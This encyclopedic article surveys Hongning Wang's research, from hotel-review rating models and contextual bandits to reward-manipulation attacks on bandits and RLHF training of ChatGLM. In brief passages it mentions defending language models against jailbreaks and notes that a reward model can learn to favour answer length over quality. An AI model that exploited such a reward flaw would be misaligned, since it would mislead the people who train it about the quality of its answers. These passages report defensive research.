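# Hongning Wang's career and research, from information retrieval to language-model safety

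## Student years at Tsinghua and Illinois, to 2014

Hongning Wang (王宏宁) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He became known for his work in search, recommendation and machine learning, and now works mainly on the training and safety of large language models. He took his first two degrees at Tsinghua and his doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to his Tsinghua faculty profile, *Hongning Wang*, he became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in August 2014 and an associate professor with tenure there in August 2020. He held Virginia's Copenhaver endowed post from December 2022, and has been a tenured associate professor at Tsinghua since September 2023. He works there with the Conversational AI (CoAI) group of Minlie Huang, with whom he wrote his first papers as a student.

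Wang trained in information retrieval, the study of finding and ranking documents that answer a person's query. A web search engine, for example, has to order a huge number of pages by how well each one meets the need behind a query of two or three words. A recommender system usually has no query, so it chooses items to show a user, such as films or hotels, from records of past behaviour. Users of both kinds of system rarely spell out what they want. A star rating states a preference explicitly, but most of the evidence is implicit feedback, meaning clicks and other behaviour from which the system has to infer a preference.

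Much of Wang's student work, whether on biology papers, hotel reviews or search logs, uses latent variables, which are quantities that a statistical model includes but the data do not show directly. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a hotel's service is latent if the reviewer leaves only an overall score. The modeller writes down how the hidden quantity would give rise to the visible data, then looks for the hidden values under which those data are most probable.

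### Mining the biology literature at Tsinghua

Wang received his bachelor's degree from Tsinghua in 2007 and his master's in 2009. In his CV, he names Xiaoyan Zhu as his master's adviser and gives his thesis title as "Generative Topic Models for Document Modeling". According to her Tsinghua University profile, *Xiaoyan ZHU*, Zhu had worked on character recognition and speech before concentrating on text from 2005. Wang wrote four papers with Zhu and Huang in 2008 and 2009. Three were about extracting facts from biology papers. The fourth, for a data-mining conference in December 2008, proposed a probabilistic model for documents with several labels.

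The biology work grew out of BioCreative, an international contest in biological text mining. One task was to decide from a title and abstract whether an article reported a physical interaction between proteins, so that database curators could skip the rest. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting and integrating rich features for biological literature classification*, reported that one of their classifiers ranked first in accuracy in the 2006 contest. It scored much lower on the official test than in their own cross-validation. The training articles spanned many years and about two-thirds were relevant, while the test articles came mostly from 2006 and half were relevant. Only a third of the 300 most telling words in the training set were also among the most telling in the test set.

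To fix this, they added features that depended less on exact vocabulary. One was a seven-character string cut from the text without regard to word boundaries, so that "interac" covers both "interact" and "interaction". Recall, the share of relevant articles that the classifier found, rose from 0.82 to 0.92, but precision, the share of its selections that were right, fell from 0.70 to 0.65. The strings alone did little to improve the combined score, which rose more when they were used with protein names and sentence templates. *Mining physical protein-protein interactions from the literature* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, described the group's wider contest entry, all of whose results ranked in the top three.

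The last of the four papers is the closest to what Wang did next. *Extract interaction detection methods from the biological literature* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2009) describes an attempt to identify which laboratory technique a paper had used to detect an interaction, since some techniques are more reliable than others. Biologists name the same technique in many ways, and a plain search for every listed synonym scored only 0.098 on the F-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's model assumed hidden topics that each make certain techniques and certain words likely, so the words of a new paper are evidence about its techniques even when no standard name appears. On the contest's 300 test papers, the model scored 0.543. The best contest entry, which relied on patterns that biologists had helped write by hand, scored 0.483.

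With 250 topics, 3,000 words and 115 techniques, that model had about 750,000 parameters to estimate, and it did well only when the training set was large. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Wang proposed the model, ran the experiments and wrote the draft; Huang directed and revised; and Zhu supervised.

Wang's curriculum vitae, which runs to early 2021, lists no paper with Huang after January 2009. They later collaborated on a much larger scale, and Tsinghua University's *Publications*, the list for Wang's present group, has some forty papers and preprints from 2024 to 2026 with both names. In moving into language-model safety, Wang therefore resumed an old partnership after a gap of well over a decade, though on a different subject.

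### Latent aspect rating analysis

At Illinois, Wang's adviser was ChengXiang Zhai, a specialist in information retrieval and text mining. In *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010) studied hotel reviews that discuss aspects such as price, room and location but give one overall score. Two reviewers may both give four stars for quite different reasons. Even a separate rating for "value" would be ambiguous, because someone who cares mostly about location may call a hotel good value despite a higher price. Wang, Lu and Zhai therefore tried to infer, for each review, a rating for each aspect of the hotel and a weight for how much that aspect counted in the reviewer's overall judgment.

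The first of the method's two stages sorts sentences by aspect. The researchers supply a few seed words for each aspect ("value", "price", "quality" and "worth" for value), and the program assigns each sentence to the aspect with which it shares the most words. It then uses a chi-square test to find the five words most strongly associated with each aspect, adds them to that aspect's list, and sorts the sentences again, for up to ten rounds.

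The second stage, latent rating regression, turns the sorted words into ratings. Write Wᵢⱼ for the frequency of word j in the part of a review about aspect i, as a share of all the words in that part. The rating sᵢ of aspect i is a sum over words,

sᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ

where βᵢⱼ is the sentiment weight of word j for that aspect. "Dirty" should pull a room rating down and "spacious" should push it up. The overall score r is then a weighted sum of the aspect ratings plus random error with variance δ²:

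r = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ + error

The reviewer's weights αᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. All reviewers share the word weights β, but each review has its own α. The model treats α as a draw from a normal distribution. Its mean μ describes what reviewers typically care about, and its covariance matrix C describes which concerns go together, such as cleanliness and the room.

An example with invented numbers shows how two people arrive at the same overall score. For the value aspect, "excellent" has a weight of 6, "worth" 4, "quality" 5 and "overpriced" −1. The weighted words in reviewer A's remarks on value are "excellent" and "worth" in equal parts, so A's value rating is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Reviewer B's are "quality" and "overpriced" in equal parts, so B's rating is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. The same calculation with other words gives their ratings for room and location.

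| | Value (rating × weight) | Room (rating × weight) | Location (rating × weight) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 5 × 0.50 | 3 × 0.25 | 3 × 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Reviewer B | 2 × 0.20 | 4 × 0.40 | 5 × 0.40 | 4.0 |

A liked the price and cared about it, while B thought the hotel overpriced but cared more about the room and the location. With B's weights, A's ratings would add up to only 3.4, below the actual score of 4. The fitting procedure uses this mismatch to infer that A cares about value.

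The fitting alternates between two steps, starting from random parameters. In the first, it holds the word weights and the typical preferences fixed, computes each review's aspect ratings from its words, and picks the α that minimises

(r − Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ)² / 2δ² + ½ (α − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α − μ)

The first term penalises weights that predict an overall score far from the actual one, and the second penalises weights far from the typical reviewer's. In the second step, the algorithm holds the inferred α fixed. It resets μ and C to the mean and covariance of those weights across all reviews, resets δ² to the average squared difference between predicted and actual overall scores, and adjusts β by gradient steps to reduce that difference. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving. A single overall score cannot determine seven ratings and seven weights, but the problem is tractable because thousands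 of reviews share one set of word weights and one distribution of preferences.

Wang and colleagues collected 235,793 TripAdvisor reviews over one month in early 2009. TripAdvisor also asked reviewers to rate seven separate aspects, and the researchers hid these ratings from the model and used them to check its output. In one example, two guests each gave the same Punta Cana resort four stars overall. The model estimated the first guest's ratings as 5.8 for cleanliness and 3.7 for value, where the guest had given 5 and 4. It estimated the second guest's as 3.5 for cleanliness and 5.0 for value, where the guest had given 4 and 5. The model correctly found that the first guest rated cleanliness above value and the second rated value above cleanliness, but its 5.8 exceeded the five-star maximum because the linear sum doesn't keep ratings within range.

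For the main numerical test, the researchers joined all the reviews of each hotel into one long document, because only 780 reviews had text on all seven aspects. They tested on 1,850 of these documents, built from 108,891 reviews. The test therefore measured how well the model recovers the average opinion of a hotel, and gives less evidence about individual reviewers, the study's main interest. The researchers compared the model with two earlier methods by Lu, Zhai and Sundaresan ("local" and "global" prediction) and two versions of support vector regression, a standard technique, one trained on overall scores and the other on the true aspect ratings.

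| Method | Correlation across aspects of one hotel | Precision in finding the ten best hotels | Correlation across hotels on one aspect | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local prediction | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Global prediction | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Regression on overall scores | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Latent rating regression | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
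| Regression on true aspect ratings | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Among the methods that used no aspect ratings, the new model was clearly the best at telling a hotel's strong points from its weak ones, and slightly better than the rest at finding the top ten hotels on an aspect. It did worse on squared error, and local prediction did better on the correlation across hotels. The researchers reasonably argued that squared error can penalise a correct ranking. If the true ratings are 3, 4 and 5, a useless guess of 4, 4, 4 has an error of 0.67, while 2, 3, 4, which gets the order right, has an error of 1. Still, a cruder method would have given users more accurate star ratings.

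Nobody had recorded the reviewers' true weights, so the evidence for that half of the model is indirect. Wang and colleagues compared the prices of hotels rated five stars for value in four cities. Hotels were cheaper where the inferred weights favoured value over location, room or service in eleven of twelve comparisons; the exception was value against service in Barcelona. They also ranked hotels for a hypothetical traveller who cared almost only about value. The top five cost an average of $413 a night when the ranking used every review, and $289 when it used only the tenth of reviewers whose weights were closest to the traveller's.

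The seed words were the obvious weakness, since someone had to know beforehand what reviewers would talk about. *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision* (Wang, Lu and Zhai, 2011) removed the need for seed words by building a topic model into the regression. Each word belongs to each aspect with some probability, and the model learns these probabilities together with the ratings and weights. The overall scores therefore help decide which words form an aspect, whereas the 2010 method assigned words to aspects before the regression. On Amazon reviews of MP3 players, which had no aspect ratings, the model associated batteries, warranties and service with poor reviews, and file formats and video with good ones.

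On 37,181 individual hotel reviews, its correlation with reviewers' ordering of aspects was 0.228, an improvement on the low 0.080 from a pipeline that ran a standard topic model and then the 2010 regression. For this test, the researchers used the full keyword list to match the learned topics to TripAdvisor's seven aspects, so the figure does not measure how well the model rates aspects without keywords. The new model also ignored sentence boundaries and often attached a general word like "nice" to the wrong aspect. When the researchers used its topics to label whole sentences and then ran the 2010 regression on combined hotel reviews, the correlation reached 0.445, compared with 0.197 for the new model alone.

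### Search logs and the dissertation

From 2012 Wang applied the same approach to search engines, where the visible data are queries and clicks. With Anlei Dong, Yi Chang and other researchers at Yahoo, he worked on news search, using clicks to learn how to weigh an article's relevance against its freshness. With Ryen White, Yang Song, Xiaodong He and others at Microsoft, he wrote papers on grouping queries that belong to one long-running task, adapting a general ranking to a single user, and predicting whether a search had satisfied the user.

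Wang's dissertation, *Computational user intent modeling* (2014), combined the two lines of research. Wang argued that keyword queries and fixed categories are too shallow to express what people want, so a system has to infer their intent from what they write and how they behave. The dissertation used reviews as evidence of what people write and search logs as evidence of how they behave. Zhai chaired the committee, whose other members were Jiawei Han, Dan Roth and Evgeniy Gabrilovich, a co-author of the news-search paper.

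Wang also lists several student awards. The most selective was a Google Ph.D. Fellowship in 2012, one of 14 that the company gave in the United States and Canada. Yahoo gave him one of its 30 Key Scientific Challenge awards the same year, and he won a Yahoo-sponsored research prize at Illinois in 2011, 2013 and 2014. He finished the doctorate in 2014 and joined the Virginia faculty that August.

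## Learning from users' clicks at the University of Virginia, 2014–2023

At Virginia, Wang moved from modelling records of past behaviour to designing algorithms that learn while people use them. He rose from assistant professor to the endowed Copenhaver post in his nine years there. According to Tsinghua University's Chinese-language profile of him, his group received eight grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), one from the Department of Energy, and support from companies including Google and Meta.

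The best known of these grants is his 2016 CAREER award, which the NSF gives to faculty early in their careers. Wang lists the award as $534,994 over five years for "Human-Centric Knowledge Discovery and Decision Optimization". In *CAREER*, a proposal for the programme, he argued that people produce and consume much of the world's data, but most of what they produce is unstructured and so hard for machines to use. In 2019, he and four co-authors won the Best Paper Award at SIGIR, a major information-retrieval conference. In 2020, he received a Google Faculty Research Award of $54,139 for work on search rankings that adapt to users while protecting their privacy.

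### Bandits and regret

A news site that learns from clicks gets feedback only on the articles it shows. If it always shows the kind of article with the best record so far, it may never learn that the reader would have preferred another kind. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. In each round, the algorithm receives a list of numbers describing each option (a feature vector), picks one option, and receives only that option's reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

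Much of the group's work built on LinUCB, an algorithm introduced in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). LinUCB gives each option x the score

θ̂ᵀx + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and picks the highest. The first term is the estimated reward, where θ̂ holds the current estimate of how much the reader likes each feature. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records which features the algorithm has already tried, so the bonus shrinks as evidence about similar options builds up, and α sets how much the algorithm explores.

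In an invented example, articles have two features, sport and politics, and α is 1. A starts at 1 for each topic and rises by 1 with each showing. The site has shown one reader 24 sport articles, which drew 10 clicks. Sport therefore has an estimate of 10/25 = 0.40, a bonus of √(1/25) = 0.20 and a score of 0.60. The site has also shown three politics articles, which drew one click in total. Politics has an estimate of 1/4 = 0.25, a bonus of √(1/4) = 0.50 and a score of 0.75, so LinUCB shows a politics article next, despite the lower estimate. If the reader ignores that article and the next, the score for politics falls to 0.65 and then 0.57, and the algorithm goes back to sport. If the reader's true click rates are 40% for sport and 20% for politics, showing the two politics articles added 0.4 clicks to the expected regret.

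The features also let the algorithm estimate the reward of articles it has never shown. An article that is half sport and half politics has an estimated reward of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325.

### Sharing what the algorithm learns about related users

A site that runs a separate LinUCB for each reader has to start from nothing with every new one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Bandits in A Collaborative Environment*, proposed an algorithm called CoLin that pools evidence across a social network. It assumes that friends influence each other's clicks. The expected reward when user u sees article x is

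Σⱼ wᵤⱼ θⱼᵀx

where θⱼ describes user j's own taste and wᵤⱼ is the influence of user j on user u. Suppose that Ann's clicks depend 70% on her own taste and 30% on Ben's, and that an article about jazz would rate 0.2 on her taste and 0.8 on his. Her expected reward is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. A click from Ann is therefore evidence about Ben as well, and CoLin uses it to update both estimates and to shrink both uncertainty bonuses. If nobody influences anybody, CoLin reduces to a separate LinUCB for each user.

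An earlier algorithm, GOB.Lin, also used social networks, but it pushed the estimated tastes of connected users towards each other, whereas CoLin allows friends to have quite different tastes. Wu and colleagues proved an upper bound on CoLin's regret that is never worse than GOB.Lin's, and that improves on running a separate LinUCB for each user when users influence one another.

In a simulation with 100 users and 300 rounds per user, separate LinUCBs had a total regret of 192, GOB.Lin 142 and CoLin 50. The test favored CoLin because the simulator generated rewards by CoLin's own formula and gave the algorithm the true influence weights. When Wu and colleagues added random errors to those weights, CoLin's regret rose to 101 at a medium level of error and 240 at the highest. At the highest level, CoLin did worse than both GOB.Lin, which had a regret of 170, and separate LinUCBs.

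The researchers also replayed ten days of Yahoo news traffic from 2009, with about 45.8 million visits. Because the data did not identify users, the researchers sorted visitors into 160 groups and estimated the influence between groups from their similarity. CoLin attracted more clicks than every rival except on the first day, when a method that clusters users did better. CoLin's running time grows with the square of the number of users, which makes it hard to use on a large site. It also assumes that the ties between users are fixed and known. Li, Wu and Wang relaxed the assumption of fixed tastes and ties in *When and Whom to Collaborate with in a Changing Environment* (2021).

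### The prize paper on learning to rank

A search engine shows a whole list of results, so it has far more possible choices than a site that picks one article. Online learning to rank uses people's clicks on search results to improve the ranking function while it serves them. In the simplest case, the ranker describes each document by a vector x of features, such as keyword matches and length, and sorts the documents by the score wᵀx, where w is the vector of weights to be learned.

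Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced a standard method, dueling bandit gradient descent, in a 2009 paper. For each query, the algorithm picks a random direction u in the space of all the weights and creates a trial ranker with weights w + δu, where w is the current weights and δ is a small step. It merges the results of the current and trial rankers into one list and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the document. If the trial ranker gets more clicks, the algorithm moves the current weights in the direction u; otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

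This works on average but is very noisy. A ranker may have hundreds of features, while a user looks at only a few documents, so most of a random change has no effect on what the user compares. If the trial ranker wins, the algorithm still adopts the whole change. The untested parts cancel out over many queries, but until then they move the weights at random and users get worse results. Some earlier remedies tried several directions at once, which made it harder to tell from a few clicks which ranker was better. Others, including one that Wang's group published in 2018, restricted the directions before the test, which risked steering the ranker towards the wrong weights.

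Wang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Reduction in Gradient Exploration for Online Learning to Rank*, kept the random trial but changed what the algorithm does after a win. The first author was Huazheng Wang, one of Hongning Wang's doctoral students. Suppose a ranker uses three features (keyword match, freshness and number of images) and the user examined two pages without images. The winning direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), puts more weight on keyword match and images. The change to the image weight cannot have affected either page's score, so the win is no evidence for it. The new method therefore keeps only (0.6, 0, 0).

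In general, the method projects u onto the space spanned by the feature vectors of the examined documents. The result, g = Au, where A is the projection matrix, changes those documents' scores exactly as u does, because the projection removes only the part of u that is perpendicular to all their feature vectors.

The argument that this adds no bias starts from the average of the winning changes over all random directions, which points along the gradient, the direction in which the ranker improves fastest. Because the user's clicks depend only on the documents examined, the gradient for that query lies in the space those documents span, so the projection leaves it unchanged and removes only noise. With d features and m examined documents, the bound on the average squared size of an update falls from 1 to m/d, or 1/70 for 700 features and ten documents. The proof treats the examined documents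 as given, though the random change helps decide which documents reach the top of the list.

A real search engine also can't detect which documents a user has examined. The researchers assumed that a user had examined every document down to the last one clicked, plus the next three. They also added ten recently examined documents to the space in case this assumption missed some.

They tested the method with simulated users on five public datasets in which people had labelled documents for relevance. A "perfect" user reads every result and never clicks an irrelevant one. A "navigational" user tends to stop at the first good result. An "informational" user clicks 40% of the irrelevant documents they read. Each test ran for 10,000 queries, and the researchers averaged 15 runs. They scored rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. They scored both the results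 served during learning and the final ranker's results on new queries. The table gives the results for informational users on Yahoo's dataset, which has 700 features. The multi-direction method tries nine random directions per query, and the restricted method is the group's own from 2018.

| Base method | Score during learning: original | Score during learning: with projection | Final ranker: original | Final ranker: with projection |
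|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit gradient descent | 1107 | 1159 | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| Multi-direction | 1147 | 1268 | 0.668 | 0.701 |
| Restricted directions | 1111 | 1205 | 0.663 | 0.685 |

Projection raised the score during learning in all 45 comparisons across the datasets and users, by between 1% and 17%, but the final ranker was worse in nine of them, by up to 5.6%. Wang and colleagues offered two explanations for the worse results. The first is that the perfect user reads the whole list, so guessing that users read only three documents after the last click leaves some out, and projection then discards useful information. The second is that the restricted method may already be biased, which projection cannot correct. The experiments provide good evidence that projection speeds up learning for simulated users, but they included no live search traffic.

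### Recommendations with reasons

Many recommender systems use latent factor models, which represent each user and each item as a short list of numbers and predict a rating by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. These models are accurate, but the numbers have no obvious meaning, so an explanation added afterwards may have little to do with how the recommendation was made. In *The FacT*, Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019) built the explanation into the model. Yiyi Tao, the first author, was a Peking University undergraduate who had visited Wang's group the summer before.

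FacT, short for "factorization tree", draws on opinions in reviews, as Wang's doctoral work on hotels had done. A program first extracts the features that reviewers mention, such as burgers or cleanliness, and whether each mention is positive or negative. FacT then builds two decision trees. The user tree sorts people by how often they mention a feature, assuming that people write about what matters to them. Each branching point divides users into those who mention the feature at least a certain number of times, those who mention it less often, and those who never do. The item tree sorts restaurants or products in the same way, by positive mentions minus negative ones.

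Users who reach the same point on the user tree share a list of latent numbers, as do items that reach the same point on the item tree. To choose each question, the algorithm tries the available features and thresholds, fits the numbers for the three resulting groups, and keeps the split with the smallest error in predicting ratings and preferences between items. It grows the user tree with the items' numbers fixed, then the item tree with the users' numbers fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling.

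FacT explains a recommendation by filling a template with features that occur on both the user's path and the item's path. A diner who often writes about burgers might read that a restaurant's good burgers match their taste. Tao and colleagues say this guarantees that the explanation is faithful to the recommendation. That is true of the numbers a group shares, but FacT also adds a correction for each user and item at the ends of the branches, and the rules do not explain those corrections.

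On Amazon reviews of phones and accessories, FacT scored 0.148 on NDCG for its top ten recommendations. The best of seven other methods, also from Wang's group, scored 0.135. On Yelp restaurant reviews the figures were 0.150 and 0.138. FacT therefore explained its recommendations without losing accuracy.

For the user study, Tao and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read a real reviewer's past reviews, then took that reviewer's point of view and rated recommendations and explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 300 questionnaires and compared FacT with two earlier explainable systems, EFM and MTER.

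| Question | Amazon: EFM | Amazon: MTER | Amazon: FacT | Yelp: EFM | Yelp: MTER | Yelp: FacT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the recommendations? | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.45 | 3.45 | 4.06 | 4.30 |
| Do the explanations match your preference? | 3.48 | 3.88 | 4.03 | 3.40 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Any idea how the system makes recommendations? | 3.07 | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.94 |

FacT's lead was statistically significant for satisfaction and understanding, but not for whether the explanations matched the reviewer's preferences. The participants were guessing at a stranger's tastes, and the question about understanding measured only whether they felt they understood the system.

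The user tree can also be used to interview new users, with questions such as "How do you like this [feature]?" at each branch. In a second study, more than 100 participants per dataset answered the questions themselves and compared FacT with an older tree-based system that asks about particular items. When they voted on which system's explanations better supported an informed decision, FacT won 71 to 33 for restaurants. Its lead of 62 to 45 for phones and accessories was not statistically significant.

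### When an attacker can steer a bandit

Anyone who can fake clicks can mislead an algorithm that learns from them. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, studied when such an attack can succeed with limited changes to the rewards the algorithm receives. The paper, again with Huazheng Wang as first author, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022 and is an early example of Hongning Wang's work on manipulated learning systems. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can alter the reward before it reaches the algorithm. The goal is to make the algorithm choose one target option in almost every round, with the total size of the alterations growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

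Against a bandit without features this is always possible. The attacker lowers the reward of every other option, the algorithm soon all but stops choosing them, and few rewards are left to alter. In a linear bandit, all options share one set of weights θ, so a false reward for one option changes the estimates for others too. Write θ* for the true weights and x̃ for the target. The attack is possible if and only if there are false weights θ̃, no larger than the model allows, with

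θ̃ᵀx̃ = θ*ᵀx̃ and θ̃ᵀx < θ*ᵀx̃ for every other option x

The false weights must leave the target's reward unchanged, because the algorithm will choose the target nearly all the time and altering its reward in every round would require too much manipulation. They must also make every other option look worse than the target.

The paper's example has three options, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and true weights (1, 1), so the true rewards are 1, 3 and 1. If the attacker's target is the first option, the false weights must have the form (a, 1) to keep its reward at 1. The other two rewards are then 2 + a and 2 − a. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and no choice of a makes the target look best. Without the third option, a = −2 would lower the second option's reward to 0 and the attack would succeed.

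When the condition holds, an attacker who knows the true weights can steer any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds toward the target. If the condition fails, ordinary LinUCB resists every attack that keeps its total changes to the rewards small, with no special defence. This protection applies only to that target. In the same example, false weights of (−1, 0) keep the third option's reward at 1 and lower the others to 0 and −1, so an attacker could still promote the third option over the better second one.

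Wang and colleagues designed an attack that does not require knowing the true weights in advance. It first makes the target look best to observe its real rewards, then uses those rewards to test the condition and choose the false weights. The attack worked in simulations against LinUCB and against an algorithm built to tolerate corrupted rewards, though the second required more manipulation of the rewards. They acknowledged that the switch between the two stages changes the pattern of rewards, and that a system monitoring for such changes could detect it.

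### Students who became professors

According to Tsinghua University, three of Wang's doctoral graduates and one of his former postdoctoral researchers became assistant professors. Two of the graduates went to Pennsylvania State University and one to Oregon State. The postdoc, Nipun Batra, worked with Wang in 2017 and 2018 on estimating how much energy each appliance in a home uses without fitting sensors to all of them. By 2021 he was at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar.

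Qingyun Wu, the first author of the CoLin paper, finished her doctorate in 2020 and, after a postdoc at Microsoft Research, was due to join Penn State in August 2021. Huazheng Wang graduated in 2021, spent a year at Princeton and has been an assistant professor at Oregon State since September 2022. His later research includes the theory of learning from human preferences. He and Wu still write papers together. One is on AutoDefense, which uses several language-model agents to defend a model against jailbreaks, prompts written to get past its safety training. Another, an ICML 2025 spotlight paper, is about identifying which agent in a team of language models caused a task to fail, and when.

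## The return to Tsinghua and training language models from feedback, 2021–2026

Wang announced on his website that he would spend his 2021–22 sabbatical in Tsinghua's computer science department, and he took up a tenured post there in 2023. At Tsinghua he turned from systems that learn from clicks to large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Like the earlier systems, these models are also trained on people's choices, usually between two answers to the same request.

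Wang works with Minlie Huang's CoAI group. Huang's Tsinghua University page lists dialogue systems, text generation and reinforcement learning for language among his interests. Two other Tsinghua computer scientists, Jie Tang and Yuxiao Dong, also co-wrote many of Wang's language-model papers. They work on GLM, a family of language models that Tsinghua researchers develop with the company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Tsinghua's list of Wang's publications includes two technical reports on these models, from June 2024 and August 2025, and credits both to the GLM team as a whole.

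Wang's group also won a first prize for technical innovation in the 2024 Qian Weichang awards for Chinese information processing. The group has launched AI Cosmos, a system in which users discuss a research idea with several AI "experts", and AI agents help turn the idea into a working program.

### The award lecture on AI and human creators

In March 2024, Wang received the 2023 Karen Spärck Jones Award, which the British Computer Society gives each year to one researcher in information retrieval and natural language processing. Tsinghua University cited his work on personalised retrieval, on optimising search and recommendation, and on game theory in *Associate Professor Wang Hongning from DCST Receives 2023 Karen Spärck Jones Award*. In his award lecture in Malta, "Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition: Symbiosis or Conflict?", he discussed whether AI that learns from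 people's work will drive those people out of the market.

The lecture shared its title with a paper led by Fan Yao of the University of Virginia. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, adapted the Tullock contest, an economic model in which each player's share of a prize equals their share of the total effort. Here the prize is the audience's attention. Each human creator i chooses how much content xᵢ to make on a topic, where the amount reflects both quality and quantity. If s is the total that humans make, the AI produces αsᵇ. The number α measures how efficiently the AI uses human work as training data, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how fast its output grows as that work accumulates. A creator's payoff is

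μsᵍ · xᵢ / (s + αsᵇ) − cᵢxᵢ^ρ

The first part is the audience for the topic, μsᵍ, multiplied by the creator's share of all content. The second is the cost of producing the content. Creators with a low cᵢ work efficiently, and since ρ is at least 1, each extra piece of content costs at least as much as the one before.

Suppose that humans make 100 units of content, α is 1 and b is 0.5. The AI then makes √100 = 10 units, and a creator with 50 units gets 50/110, or 45%, of the attention. If human output fell to 25, the AI would make 5 units, but its share would rise from 9% to 17%. The AI's output therefore depends on human output but falls more slowly.

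Yao and colleagues first treated the AI as a separate competitor. They proved that when b is at least as large as g, the contest has exactly one equilibrium, a state in which no creator gains by changing their output. They also derived upper and lower bounds on total human output in a large market, and concluded that the AI can change this total only by a constant factor. They described this as symbiosis, but the lower bound falls as α rises, so the theorem allows a steep drop in human output if the AI uses data very efficiently.

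In the second version of the contest, every creator can stop making content and use the AI for free. In the example above, with nobody yet using the AI, a creator who makes 5 of the 100 units has 5% of the attention. Switching would give them √95, or about 9.7 units, and a 9% share at no cost. A creator who makes 50 units would fall from 50% to 12%, so they have much more reason to keep working. Yao and colleagues proved that, for a single topic and under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch and the most efficient continue. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly everyone switches.

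With several topics, there may be no equilibrium. In the paper's example, one creator adopts the AI and a rival responds by making less content. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator stops using it, the rival tries it, and the cycle starts again.

Simulations with randomly drawn costs mostly matched the theory. As the AI improved, both total human output and creators' combined payoff fell. The few creators who kept working did better on average because they had fewer human rivals. In a simulation with five topics, creators favoured the popular ones while the AI was weak and moved towards niche topics once it passed a certain strength. When the researchers looked for other equilibria, high-cost creators were still the most likely to switch, but the choices of creators with mid-range costs were harder to predict.

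"Symbiosis" is a generous word for an outcome in which many people give up creative work and those who remain prosper. The model also leaves out much of how people use AI. It assumes that a creator uses AI for everything or not at all, so nobody edits an AI draft, and that the AI learns only from human work on the topic. Staff from the advertising company Criteo who attended the lecture praised the modelling but noted that it ignored regulation and more complex consumer behaviour. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) presents a later model with a bleaker result, in which human creation on each topic eventually stops in some domains.

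### Training a deployed chatbot on people's preferences

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but may not answer a question usefully. Developers therefore train it on good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

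RLHF starts with a reward model, which learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. The scores imply a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

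average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started as. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so this penalty discourages the language model from drifting towards strange answers that happen to score well.

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) described in *ChatGLM-RLHF* how they used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train ChatGLM, a chatbot already in public use. Wang was ninth of the eleven authors. The team first removed requests that were unclear or impossible to answer, such as one for tomorrow's winning lottery number. Annotators then compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and safety, producing 221,866 comparisons for training the reward model.

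People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to score length instead of quality. To prevent this, the team grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in length, then balanced each group so that people preferred the longer answer as often as the shorter one.

Scores also varied by task. If poems usually scored about 5 and maths answers about 1, a poor poem scoring 4.8 would earn a higher reward than a good maths answer scoring 1.5. The team therefore subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same request. With reference scores of 5 and 1, the poem's reward would be −0.2 and the maths answer's would be 0.5.

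During RLHF, the model also lost some behaviors it had learned earlier. It began to call itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM, and sometimes made errors in JSON, a data format that other programs need to read. The team reduced these losses by continuing to train on some human-written answers during RLHF.

To measure the gain, annotators compared the 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF on 400 requests in Chinese. Their instructions were to call a tie unless one answer was clearly better.

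| Task | RLHF model better | Tie | Earlier model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
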